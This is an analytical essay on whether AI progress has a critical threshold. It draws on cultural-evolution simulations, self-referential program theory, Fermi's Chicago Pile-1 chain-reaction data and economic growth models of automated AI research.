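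Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated how groups accumulate cultural traits. Each simulated culture began with two simple traits and went through 5,000 events. In each event, the group invented a trait from scratch, combined two traits, modified one, or lost one, with less useful traits more likely to be lost. They represented more accurate copying by a lower rate of loss. They found that small changes in fidelity could lead to cumulative culture. Combining and modifying traits mattered less, and invention from scratch seemed unimportant.

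A threshold follows almost directly from these rules. Every event either adds a trait or removes one, so the number of traits tends to grow when losses make up less than half of all events. Leaving aside the model's limits on inventions and combinations, a culture gains about 500 traits over the whole run if 45% of events are losses, but never builds up more than a few if 55% are. The simulation shows that a small change in copying can be enough to cross the threshold, but it doesn't establish where real apes or early humans stood relative to it.

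In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna and colleagues (2018) also let brains evolve. Simulated individuals inherited a brain size and a tendency to learn either alone or from others. Bigger brains raised the risk of death but could hold more knowledge, which lowered that risk. The simulations ran for 200,000 generations, about the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

When everyone began as a social learner, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. When the population began with individuals who mostly learned alone, which the researchers consider more realistic, the threshold rose to nearly 100%. They warn that this second threshold may be too high because they deliberately put social learning at a disadvantage. Other conditions also mattered, including ancestors who were good at learning alone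 and an environment where knowledge was beneficial.

A simpler calculation helps show where the sharpness comes from. Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a share τ (tau) of the total. The total settles at 1/(1 − τ), which is 4 units for τ = 75%, 6.7 for 85%, 20 for 95% and 100 for 99%. This curve is steep but has no critical point below 100%. The simulations have one because copying others helps only when others know something worth copying. At some levels of copying accuracy, a population of loners can therefore stay stuck while a population of social learners would keep accumulating knowledge, much as the two-state system stays where it started.

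Experiments with people support the importance of accurate copying. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review, describes studies in which chains of participants passed on designs for paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when participants could teach or use language. They could also accumulate when nobody understood why a design worked, as long as people copied the successful ones. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* found that even simple simulated travellers improved gradually across generations. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that social transmission itself makes culture accumulate, without any special mental ability.

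If culture explains most of the gap in ability between humans and other apes, the gap is weak evidence that a single AI system would make a sudden jump. Language models already learn much of human culture from their training text, and developers can copy a finished model exactly. What one copy learns on a job is harder to pass on to the others. A better way for AI systems to share what they learn could therefore make the whole group suddenly more capable, even if no individual model became more intelligent.

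### One scale or many

The AI systems of 2026 are very uneven in ability, whereas one might expect a system to become good at everything at about the same time if general intelligence were all or nothing. The four-part version of Epoch AI's index showed that they are further ahead in scientific knowledge than in fluid intelligence, which is roughly the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect this unevenness to continue. They develop an argument by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI systems "savant systems" when they greatly exceed people at some things and fall well short at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers more goals and environments. But there are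 a vast number of both, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count.

Suppose one system scores 90 on mathematics and 30 on understanding everyday scenes, while another scores 50 and 60. If the two skills count equally, the first system has the higher average, 60 to 55. If scenes count twice as much as mathematics, the second does, 57 to 50. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that general intelligence isn't something a system simply has or lacks. They add that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks it, any more than optical illusions prove that people do.

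In practice the scale may be less arbitrary than this suggests, since a single number predicts most current models' benchmark scores fairly well. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an IQ test may track wider abilities in humans because human minds are alike, and that it need not do so for other kinds of minds. The same caution applies to the single number, since the models on today's benchmarks are also fairly alike. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar view, that machines can exceed humans on some dimensions and remain merely different on others.

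However, a threshold doesn't require a single scale. A universal computer, for example, may be slower at arithmetic than a chip that can only do arithmetic. Ruthenis could accept that AI is uneven and still maintain that one mechanism is either present or absent. The unevenness is stronger evidence against the idea that this mechanism would improve every skill at once. If skills reach human level at different times, their average will rise smoothly.

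Unevenness could even make some changes look more abrupt. AI Impacts describes an argument that an AI able to replace a person must be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will be far better than people at many of them. For example, the first safe driverless car might be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles. But people can use some of these skills before an AI can do the whole job. Drivers already use computers for navigation, though they can't as easily use a computer's quick reactions. Schneider also warns that anyone who waits for AI to resemble a normal person before expecting superintelligence might be caught off guard.

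### A threshold of self-reference

In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang proposed in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that the threshold lies in a system's knowledge of itself. They start from von Neumann's observation that machines usually build things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and evolve greater complexity. He believed that machines below a critical size could make only simpler machines, while those above it could make machines at least as complex as themselves.

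Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine contains a blueprint of itself. One part copies the blueprint, another builds whatever the blueprint describes, and a controller gives the new machine its own copy. A program that prints its own code does something similar in a few lines. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved more generally that, for any mechanical way of rewriting programs, some program behaves exactly like its rewritten version. In effect, a program can obtain its own code and calculate with it.

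Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and rewrites its code accordingly. They prove that a program with this design can become any other program through a finite series of rewrites. They also prove that any finite, self-contained program with complete and directed control over its own modification must contain a full description of itself and a way to read it. They conjecture that only systems with this design can keep improving themselves without human help.

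The theorems concern the structure of a program and don't guarantee that a rewrite will improve it. A design that can reach every program can also reach every worse one. Kleene's theorem applies to every universal programming language, so self-reference alone is easy to achieve, and a program that prints its own code can do so forever without improving.

Whether AI needs this design is more doubtful. The proof of necessity assumes a self-contained program, but an AI system that works on its successor can use outside tests, read the training code and run experiments. Human engineers have improved computers for decades without a complete description of their own brains. The paper's own biological analogy also supports this doubt. Zhang and colleagues explain how random changes to the blueprints of self-copying machines could lead to Darwinian evolution, even though those machines never simulate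 themselves.

The paper cites Self-Refine, a method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, as evidence that current AI is below the threshold. The method's gains level off after a few rounds. Models also often fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. But a lack of reliable feedback could explain both results without any threshold in self-knowledge. The paper treats model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose variety, as a separate obstacle, because it would happen even to a system that understood itself perfectly.

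Zhang and colleagues describe today's language models as "quasi-introspective". The models can partly predict what they know, for example, but no study has established that they can read and control their own weights. Researchers have no agreed scale for this kind of self-knowledge, so the conjecture gives no width for the transition and no way to tell how close current systems are to it.

### Which versions can be tested

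Deutsch's claim is hard to test because it concerns what a mind can do in principle. Any failure could be due to a lack of time, memory or knowledge, and no finite list of successes proves that a mind can explain everything.

Ruthenis's version is easier to test, though he doubts that behaviour alone can settle it. He discusses training an AI only on what people knew up to some date, then seeing whether it can make later discoveries. The AI might make discoveries from a few years later by combining known ideas from distant fields, but most humans would also fail to make those from eighty years later. Shah suggested removing one field, such as computational complexity theory, and giving the AI the problems that led people to invent that field.

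Either test would be much more informative if many fields were left out of the training data and the models were closely spaced in size. If generality is binary and transforms what a system can do, models should reinvent almost nothing up to some size and then start to reinvent many unrelated fields. If Shah is right, they should make partial progress first and succeed in different fields at different sizes. The experiment would be expensive, and removing every trace of a field would be difficult.

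Ruthenis replied that a weak general mind might look just like a very capable system that isn't general, so only tools that examine a system's internal workings could tell them apart. When Shah asked how he knew that humans are generally intelligent, Ruthenis relied mostly on introspection and theory. Shah thought the best evidence was that humans do science. If behaviour can show that people are generally intelligent, it should eventually be able to show the same of AI.

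The cultural threshold makes the clearest prediction. Researchers could give a long series of tasks to a chain of identical AI agents, let each agent leave notes for the next, and vary the share of the notes that survives. If the simulations apply to AI, a small change in that share should sometimes determine whether skill keeps accumulating, and chains that begin with more knowledge should be able to keep accumulating skill even when copying is less accurate. The experiment would also measure the transition width directly.

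The self-reference conjecture would be testable if its proponents specified how many rounds of improvement count as sustained and how much outside help is allowed. A system that kept improving for that long without a full description of itself would then refute it.

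## The nuclear chain reaction as a model

Gaining an ability such as coherent agency or full generality might raise AI's capability once, whereas a loop in which AI improves AI could keep raising it. The usual model for such a loop is the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists know exactly where a chain reaction's threshold lies and what determines its speed, so it is a good example of how threshold and speed differ.

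When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some escape from the surrounding material, impurities absorb others, and the rest may split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions cause 900 more, which cause 810, and fifty generations later there are about five. If k is 1.1, there are about 117,000.

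Uranium also releases a few neutrons spontaneously, so fission never stops completely in a pile with k below 1. Each spontaneous fission starts a chain of 1 + k + k² + … fissions, which adds up to 1/(1 − k). That is 10 fissions if k is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. If k is above 1, the sum has no limit and the fission rate never levels off.

### Chicago Pile-1

In the autumn of 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked graphite bricks and lumps of uranium under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so each new layer raised k. To avoid reaching the critical size by accident, the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre every night and measured its radioactivity in the morning. The table gives some of the results from *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952).

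| Layers | Neutron intensity (counts per minute) | Effective radius squared, divided by intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no steady level | – |

The intensity rose almost 300-fold before the pile became critical, but it is hard to tell from such a curve where it will go to infinity. The quantity in the last column is easier to use because in theory it falls to zero at the critical point. A straight line through the values for 51 and 54 layers reaches zero just before layer 56, which is about where Fermi placed the critical point. Even a line through the values for 15 and 29 layers would have put it at layer 49.

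Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the finished pile below the threshold. On 2 December the team drew out the last strip in steps, and each time the neutron intensity rose and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the strip pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that the intensity would keep climbing, which it did. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, follows the usual account, in which the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a 16,000-fold increase over 14 doublings, before Fermi shut the pile down. In his own report, Fermi gave a doubling time of about one minute with the cadmium fully out and wrote that automatic safety rods ended the run at about half a watt.

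Some of the physicists' advance calculations were wrong. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for. Fermi concluded that tests on smaller piles had probably underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004, at least five times the final excess of k over 1. The team knew from theory what to measure, but they needed the nightly measurements to find the threshold.

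### Prompt and delayed neutrons

When k is slightly above 1, the doubling time is about 0.69 × (generation time)/(k − 1). At k = 1.0006, the number of fissions takes about 1,155 generations to double. Doubling could still be very quick, because most neutrons cause their next fission within a tiny fraction of a second.

The reaction in the pile grew slowly because about 0.65% of the neutrons were delayed. Most neutrons are "prompt", meaning they come out at the moment of fission, but the delayed ones come out seconds later, when fragments of the split atom decay. A doubling time of one to two minutes implies an average generation of 0.05 to 0.1 seconds. The delayed neutrons accounted for nearly all of that time, so they must have been about 8 to 16 seconds late on average.

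The prompt neutrons alone had a multiplication factor of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, so every chain would have died out without the delayed neutrons. This dependence made the pile easy to control. When one of the control strips was a centimetre past the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to grow 2.7-fold. An operator could hold the power steady by moving a strip a centimetre or two now and then.

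Prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction once k passes about 1.0065, a point known as prompt criticality. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) calculates that if k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. This implies a generation time of about 0.09 milliseconds. The table uses this generation time and another of about 20 microseconds, which researchers at Los Alamos measured in a different assembly.

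| Neutrons sustaining the reaction | Excess over 1 | Generation time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and delayed | 0.0006 | 0.1 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Prompt only | 0.0006 | 0.09 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Prompt only | 0.006 | 0.09 milliseconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Prompt only | 0.0006 | 20 microseconds | 0.02 seconds |

Yudkowsky's generation time is probably too short for a graphite pile, where about a millisecond is more typical. With a millisecond generation time, the doubling time would be about a second, still roughly a hundred times shorter than the pile's actual doubling time.

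In early 1945 the Los Alamos group deliberately went past prompt criticality by dropping a slug of uranium through a hole in a larger assembly. Frisch (1945) reports in *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* that the neutrons multiplied by up to 10¹², or 40 doublings, in about a hundredth of a second. The same growth would have taken 40 to 80 minutes in Chicago Pile-1.

The same experiments show that a very fast reaction can end early. Frisch expected that if the slug had stuck in the middle, the explosion would have been equivalent to only a few ounces of high explosive. One burst heated the material until it swelled, which lowered k so much that the group couldn't produce more bursts with it. A reaction's speed depends on k and the generation time, but its size also depends on how long k stays above 1.

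### From Turing's minds to self-improving AI

The comparison between minds and chain reactions goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which answers Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On this view, a person can give a machine an idea and get a response, but the machine then stops responding, just as the disturbance from a neutron dies away in an atomic pile below critical size. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would keep growing. Turing asked, "Is there a corresponding phenomenon for minds, and is there one for machines?" He thought most human minds were "subcritical" and produced, on average, less than one idea for each idea they received, but that a few could turn one idea into a whole theory.

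Turing used the comparison to ask about originality, and in it ideas multiply within a mind that does not itself change. Yudkowsky (2008) applied the comparison to machines that improve themselves, and suggested that an AI's intelligence could leap upwards once it passed "some threshold of criticality". Slow progress below a threshold may be a poor guide to what happens above it. Yudkowsky recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, when splitting a handful of nuclei took hours or weeks of work.

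By 2013 Yudkowsky was more careful. He wrote in a footnote that "No argument by analogy is intended", and he used the pile to set out three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement makes the next so much harder that progress soon stalls. In an "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1 and AI gradually speeds up a growing world economy. In an "intelligence explosion", the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, for example by rewriting its own software, without waiting for new chip factories. The factories play the role of delayed neutrons, so the second and third cases differ partly in generation time.

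On their companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) use Fermi's pile to argue that people need to understand a process before they push it past a threshold. They point out that only 0.65% separates a working reactor from prompt criticality, and that Fermi stayed within that margin because he knew what lay beyond it. They write that people are "very, very far" from understanding AI that well. They acknowledge that nuclear physicists could be surprised too, as when the Castle Bravo bomb test had three times the expected yield because an ingredient they had thought inert was not.

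The story is good evidence that a small change can matter enormously and that theory can predict this. It doesn't show that AI has such a threshold. A reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky's 2008 post about the pile, similarly objected that Fermi had a precise model that predicted the change, whereas Yudkowsky hadn't said where Hanson's model of AI progress went wrong.

### How well the comparison fits AI

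A single nuclear pile's change from inert to reactive is easy to confuse with the jump in the power of explosives. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, separates the two. Nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. Older explosives also worked by chain reaction, so the jump came mainly from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy, which is far more concentrated. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI to this change of energy source, so the size of the nuclear jump is weak evidence of how far an AI feedback loop would go.

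The pile also has two variables where simple models of self-improvement have one, as a reader of the 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky pointed out. One is k, which depends on the amount and arrangement of the uranium, and the other is the number of neutrons. Ten neutrons will tend to multiply in a pile with k = 1.0006, while a trillion will decline towards a steady level in one with k = 0.9994. In the simple models, intelligence is both the quantity that grows and the quantity that determines how fast it grows.

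The reader suggested fire as a better comparison. A match goes out under a damp log that a bonfire would set alight, so whether the log catches depends on how much heat is already there. A system with two stable states behaves this way. If AI is like fire, a large enough outside push, such as a big increase in computing power, could start a self-sustaining process.

One could restore the second variable by letting k be the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. But better AI might raise k by doing more of the research, whereas neutrons don't add uranium to the pile. Fermi found that k varied only slightly in his pile, mainly because of changes in atmospheric pressure. If AI progress raises its own k, it could speed up much more than the reaction in his pile did.

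Research can also get harder, which would lower k. Every fission is like the last, but Yudkowsky conceded in his 2008 post that nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. Suppose each improvement leads to 1.1 more at first, and this factor falls by 1% every generation. The number of improvements per generation peaks after ten generations, 65% above its starting level, and returns to that level after twenty. With a constant factor of 1.1, it would have grown almost sevenfold by then. Fermi's pile used up a negligible share of its uranium, so its k could stay above 1 for as long as he wanted. A similar test for AI research has to account for new discoveries becoming harder to make.

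Because people keep driving it, AI progress below the threshold is more like a pile with its own supply of spontaneous neutrons than a subcritical reaction that dies down. If AI turned each human improvement into a chain of further improvements with a multiplication factor of 0.5, total progress would be twice what people achieved alone, and at 0.9 it would be ten times as much. Progress would speed up noticeably before the threshold, as the neutron intensity did, provided the factor rose slowly enough for each level to take effect.

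A neutron is used up when it causes a fission, but improvements in AI accumulate. If all the researchers stopped work, AI would keep its existing capability. Neutron intensity is therefore more like the rate of progress than the level of capability, and the first sign of crossing k = 1 would be a rate that kept rising without extra human effort.

Crossing the threshold need not cause a sudden jump. A nuclear pile's long-run behavior changes completely at k = 1, but just above that point its intensity can take hours to double. The claim that a self-sustaining loop has a sharp threshold carries over to AI fairly well, as long as k doesn't fall too quickly. Whether AI capability would then jump suddenly depends on how far k rises and how long each round of improvement takes, neither of which can be inferred from the nuclear case.

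Finding the threshold in advance would also be harder for AI. The Los Alamos group couldn't take steady measurements past prompt criticality without blowing up the assembly, so they extrapolated from safer arrangements after checking roughly that the effects of their controls on k added together. AI researchers have no comparable rule for combining the effects of improvements, and no natural unit for counting them. A new training method and a slightly faster program might each count as one improvement, though the first could lead to a hundred others and the second to none.

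## The condition for AI research to sustain its own acceleration

Researchers can measure improvements in AI by how much computing power they save, rather than by counting them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the efficiency of AI software as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700, which is a 700-fold rise in efficiency by this measure. Economists can use such a measure to state a condition for AI research to keep accelerating without extra people or chips.

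### The standard model

The usual starting point is an equation from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on growth:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding, and is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make discoveries only 1.52 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

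Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate to 71% of its previous value. To keep growth steady, a laboratory would need 78% more researchers for every doubling of efficiency. Each doubling of research input therefore supports r = λ/β = 1.2 doublings of efficiency, where r is the returns to research.

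### When AI supplies the labour

Once AI systems can do research as well as people, each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more of them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes recent models that represent this by setting L = CA, where C is the amount of compute. The growth rate then becomes δ C^λ A^(λ−β).

Doubling A now doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With compute fixed, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. The table uses an assumed β of 0.5.

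| λ | r | Growth rate after one doubling of A | Growth rate after ten doublings of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 93% of the original | 50% of the original |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 107% | 200% |

In the long run, growth fades if r is below 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and is singular if r is above 1, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen, since some limit would presumably prevent it. In the short run, the three cases are hard to tell apart. Even at r = 1.2, efficiency has to rise about a thousandfold before its growth rate doubles.

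Ord's paper uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, so his r in the bottom row of the table would be 1.1 instead of 1.2. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ.

Ord says the model describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research to raise their own intelligence. The model also treats a saving in training as an equal saving in running the finished system, though the two may differ for any particular improvement.

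### Two other forms of the condition

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They add up all the effects that a 1% rise in efficiency has on the pace of further improvement. One effect is direct, since past discoveries make the next ones harder or easier to find. Another comes through AI capability, because better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. If the total is above 1%, the acceleration sustains itself.

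In the standard model, the direct route contributes 1 − β. The route through capability contributes λ, provided that more capability only means more AI researchers. The condition is then 1 − β + λ > 1, or λ > β. For λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the total is 1.1, which equals Ord's r.

The elasticity version makes it easier to see where a loop might be weak. If a 1% gain in efficiency raised capability by only 0.5%, the route through capability would contribute 0.3 instead of 0.6. The total would be 0.8, and growth would slow.

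Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by asking whether a small improvement reproduces itself. He divides the feedback gain (how strongly a rise in capability boosts later research) by the hardening of the frontier (how much harder the same rise makes further progress). If this ratio, which he calls a reproduction number, is above 1, successive development cycles amplify small improvements.

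Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, x. If x = ln A, the standard model becomes

dx/dt = δ C^λ × e^(λx) × e^(−βx)

The feedback gain is λ and the hardening is β, so the reproduction number is simply r.

### The threshold is in the loop

In all of these conditions, the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research, relative to the growing difficulty of the research, has to pass a critical value. None of them includes a level of intelligence.

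In this model, more compute or funding doesn't help an AI workforce cross the threshold. At λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, doubling the compute speeds up research by 32%, but r stays at 0.8 and growth still slows as efficiency rises. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a loop has become supercritical.

A laboratory might cross the threshold without a better model. Burtsev calculates the reproduction number by multiplying the potential feedback gain by the share that survives testing and integration into the next system, then dividing by the hardening. If the potential gain is 0.8 and the hardening is 0.5, raising this share from 50% to 75% raises the reproduction number from 0.8 to 1.2. Faster review of AI-written code could increase the share. Even a highly autonomous system could have a weak feedback loop if most of its work failed the tests.

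One of Burtsev's invented scenarios illustrates how a more capable AI need not have a stronger feedback loop. His scale puts current AI at 0, AGI at 0.5, and the limit of current research methods at 1. As capability rises, more of each gain carries over to the next system, but less remains to be discovered. The reproduction number starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 when capability is 0.2, and falls back to about 0.75 at 0.5, so the loop is no stronger at AGI than it was at the start.

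Cunningham and colleagues point out that full automation of AI research need not lead to Good's intelligence explosion. Automation lets better AI speed up AI research, but the acceleration sustains itself only if r is above 1.

### Partial automation

People still do part of the work, which weakens the loop. Suppose AI supplies a share s of research labour, so that a 1% rise in AI labour raises total research labour by s%. The condition then becomes sλ > β, or sr > 1. Cunningham and colleagues derive a weight similar to s from budgets. If a laboratory spends efficiently, the weight on AI labour equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI.

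With r = 1.2, AI would have to supply 83% of the labour before the acceleration could sustain itself. It would need to supply 50% with r = 2 and 25% with r = 4. If r is below 1, even complete automation isn't enough.

If automation increases gradually, a loop approaches this threshold gradually too, and growth doesn't change suddenly when the loop crosses it. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, as before, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 1.4% when AI supplies 80% of the labour and raises it by 2.8% when AI supplies 90%.

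Progress can speed up a great deal before the loop sustains itself. If the number of human researchers and the amount of compute grow at the same steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r/(1 − sr) times as fast as they do. For r = 1.2, that is 1.2 times as fast with no automation, 3 times at 50% and 12 times at 75%. The formula for a subcritical nuclear pile has the same denominator, with k in place of sr. Near the threshold, though, growth takes a long time to reach these rates.

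Assuming a constant weight s is convenient, but it may overstate AI's contribution. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that the effect of AI on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. When bottlenecks are strong, doing some tasks much faster adds little unless the others also speed up.

The same can happen within the software. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, but however much the step improves, overall efficiency can't more than double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven improvement to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the unimproved step uses most of the compute. They add that some components are near a natural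 limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

### Compute as a bottleneck

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. If compute is fixed, a growing AI workforce can run fewer experiments per researcher. How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace compute.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become half as expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use 2^σ times as many researchers per unit of compute. That is four times as many if σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as many if σ is 0.5. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. (Burtsev uses the same letter for the hardening of the frontier.)

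The table shows how much total research effort rises as labour grows and compute stays fixed, if the two start out equally important.

| Labour | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |

When the inputs are complements, effort cannot exceed a fixed limit (2 in this example). *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what each case implies for explosive growth with fixed compute.

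- If σ is above 1, the condition is still λ > β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ has to be multiplied by labour's share of research effort, much as it is under partial automation.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so that progress gets easier as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

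The condition is for growth without limit, so a temporary acceleration could still occur when inputs are complements. In the last column of the table, a 1% rise in labour adds 0.5% to effort at first, but only 0.33% once labour has doubled. If r were 3, the strength of the loop would start at 1.5 and fall to 1 after the doubling. The acceleration would then end, but the gains would remain.

There are reasonable arguments that labour and compute are substitutes, and that they are complements. More labour can go into designing better experiments or learning more from small ones. But sceptics argue that ideas eventually need large tests. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, the relevant input is the number of such experiments they can run. Better algorithms don't increase that number, because they raise the effective size of the leading model as much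 as they increase what the research budget can do. Whitfill and Wu estimate that labour and compute are substitutes when they count raw compute, and complements when they count near-frontier experiments.

Training compute could also be a bottleneck, since some algorithms help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 does nothing unless compute also increases. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress favoured large scales, but this may reflect what developers were looking for. Compute was growing quickly, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that used it, and they might have found others if it had been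 scarce.

Crowding could also get worse as the workforce grows. The standard model assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. If λ fell from 0.6 to 0.4 as the AI workforce grew, and β stayed at 0.5, r would drop from 1.2 to 0.8. The article still calls a technological explosion probable once research is automated.

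### Laboratories that are supercritical only together

AI labs read one another's papers, reuse one another's software and hire one another's staff. An improvement at one lab can therefore lead to further improvements at others, and some of these may benefit the first lab.

Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.8 further units at the same laboratory and 0.3 at the other. The table shows the improvements that follow from a single unit at laboratory A.

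| Round | New improvement at A | New improvement at B | Total | A on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.61 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.59 | 0.11 |

Each laboratory is subcritical alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Burtsev proves that a network of any number of laboratories is supercritical if the grid of all its reproduction numbers, within and between laboratories, has a spectral radius above 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which the total eventually grows each round.

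For two subcritical laboratories to sustain acceleration together, the product of the two transfers must exceed the product of the amounts by which each laboratory falls short of 1. Here it does, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Improvements must therefore flow both ways. If B learned from A but A learned nothing from B, every improvement would eventually die out, however much B learned.

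Someone measuring only one company could therefore miss the threshold, because that company's loop could be subcritical while the industry as a whole was supercritical. But Burtsev's equations probably make collective criticality look too easy, because in them progress at one laboratory never makes discovery harder at another. Real laboratories draw on many of the same ideas, so a discovery at one may partly replace a discovery that another was about to make.

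### Hardware and the wider economy

The conditions so far hold compute fixed, but better AI can also lead to more and better chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several research sectors and to the economy that pays for them. Better software can speed up hardware research, and better hardware can run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none would be enough alone. The mathematics is the same as for the laboratories, with stocks such as software and compute in their place.

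Cunningham and colleagues analyze a version in which AI capability raises economic output, which pays for more compute and data. The total strength of the feedback is the sum of the strengths of the individual loops. In the simple case, the software loop contributes r and the economic loops contribute the rest.

If λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8. Suppose also that doubling either software efficiency or training compute doubles capability, and that a 1% rise in capability raises output by 0.1%. Extra training compute then adds 0.1 to the total. If discovery speeds up by 0.4% with a 1% rise in compute for running AI researchers, and by 0.2% with a 1% rise in compute for experiments, spending on these adds another 0.12. The total is 1.02, just above the threshold.

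Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as automation advanced fast enough, which means the share of automated tasks has to keep rising.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. But "output" in their model can also mean a single company's revenue, and AI companies already use revenue from better models to buy more chips.

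### Acceleration that stays within AI research

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which speeds up algorithmic research, from broad capability, which raises economic output. The economic loops depend on broad capability, but the condition for the software loop includes only narrow capability, so software efficiency could accelerate without a matching acceleration elsewhere.

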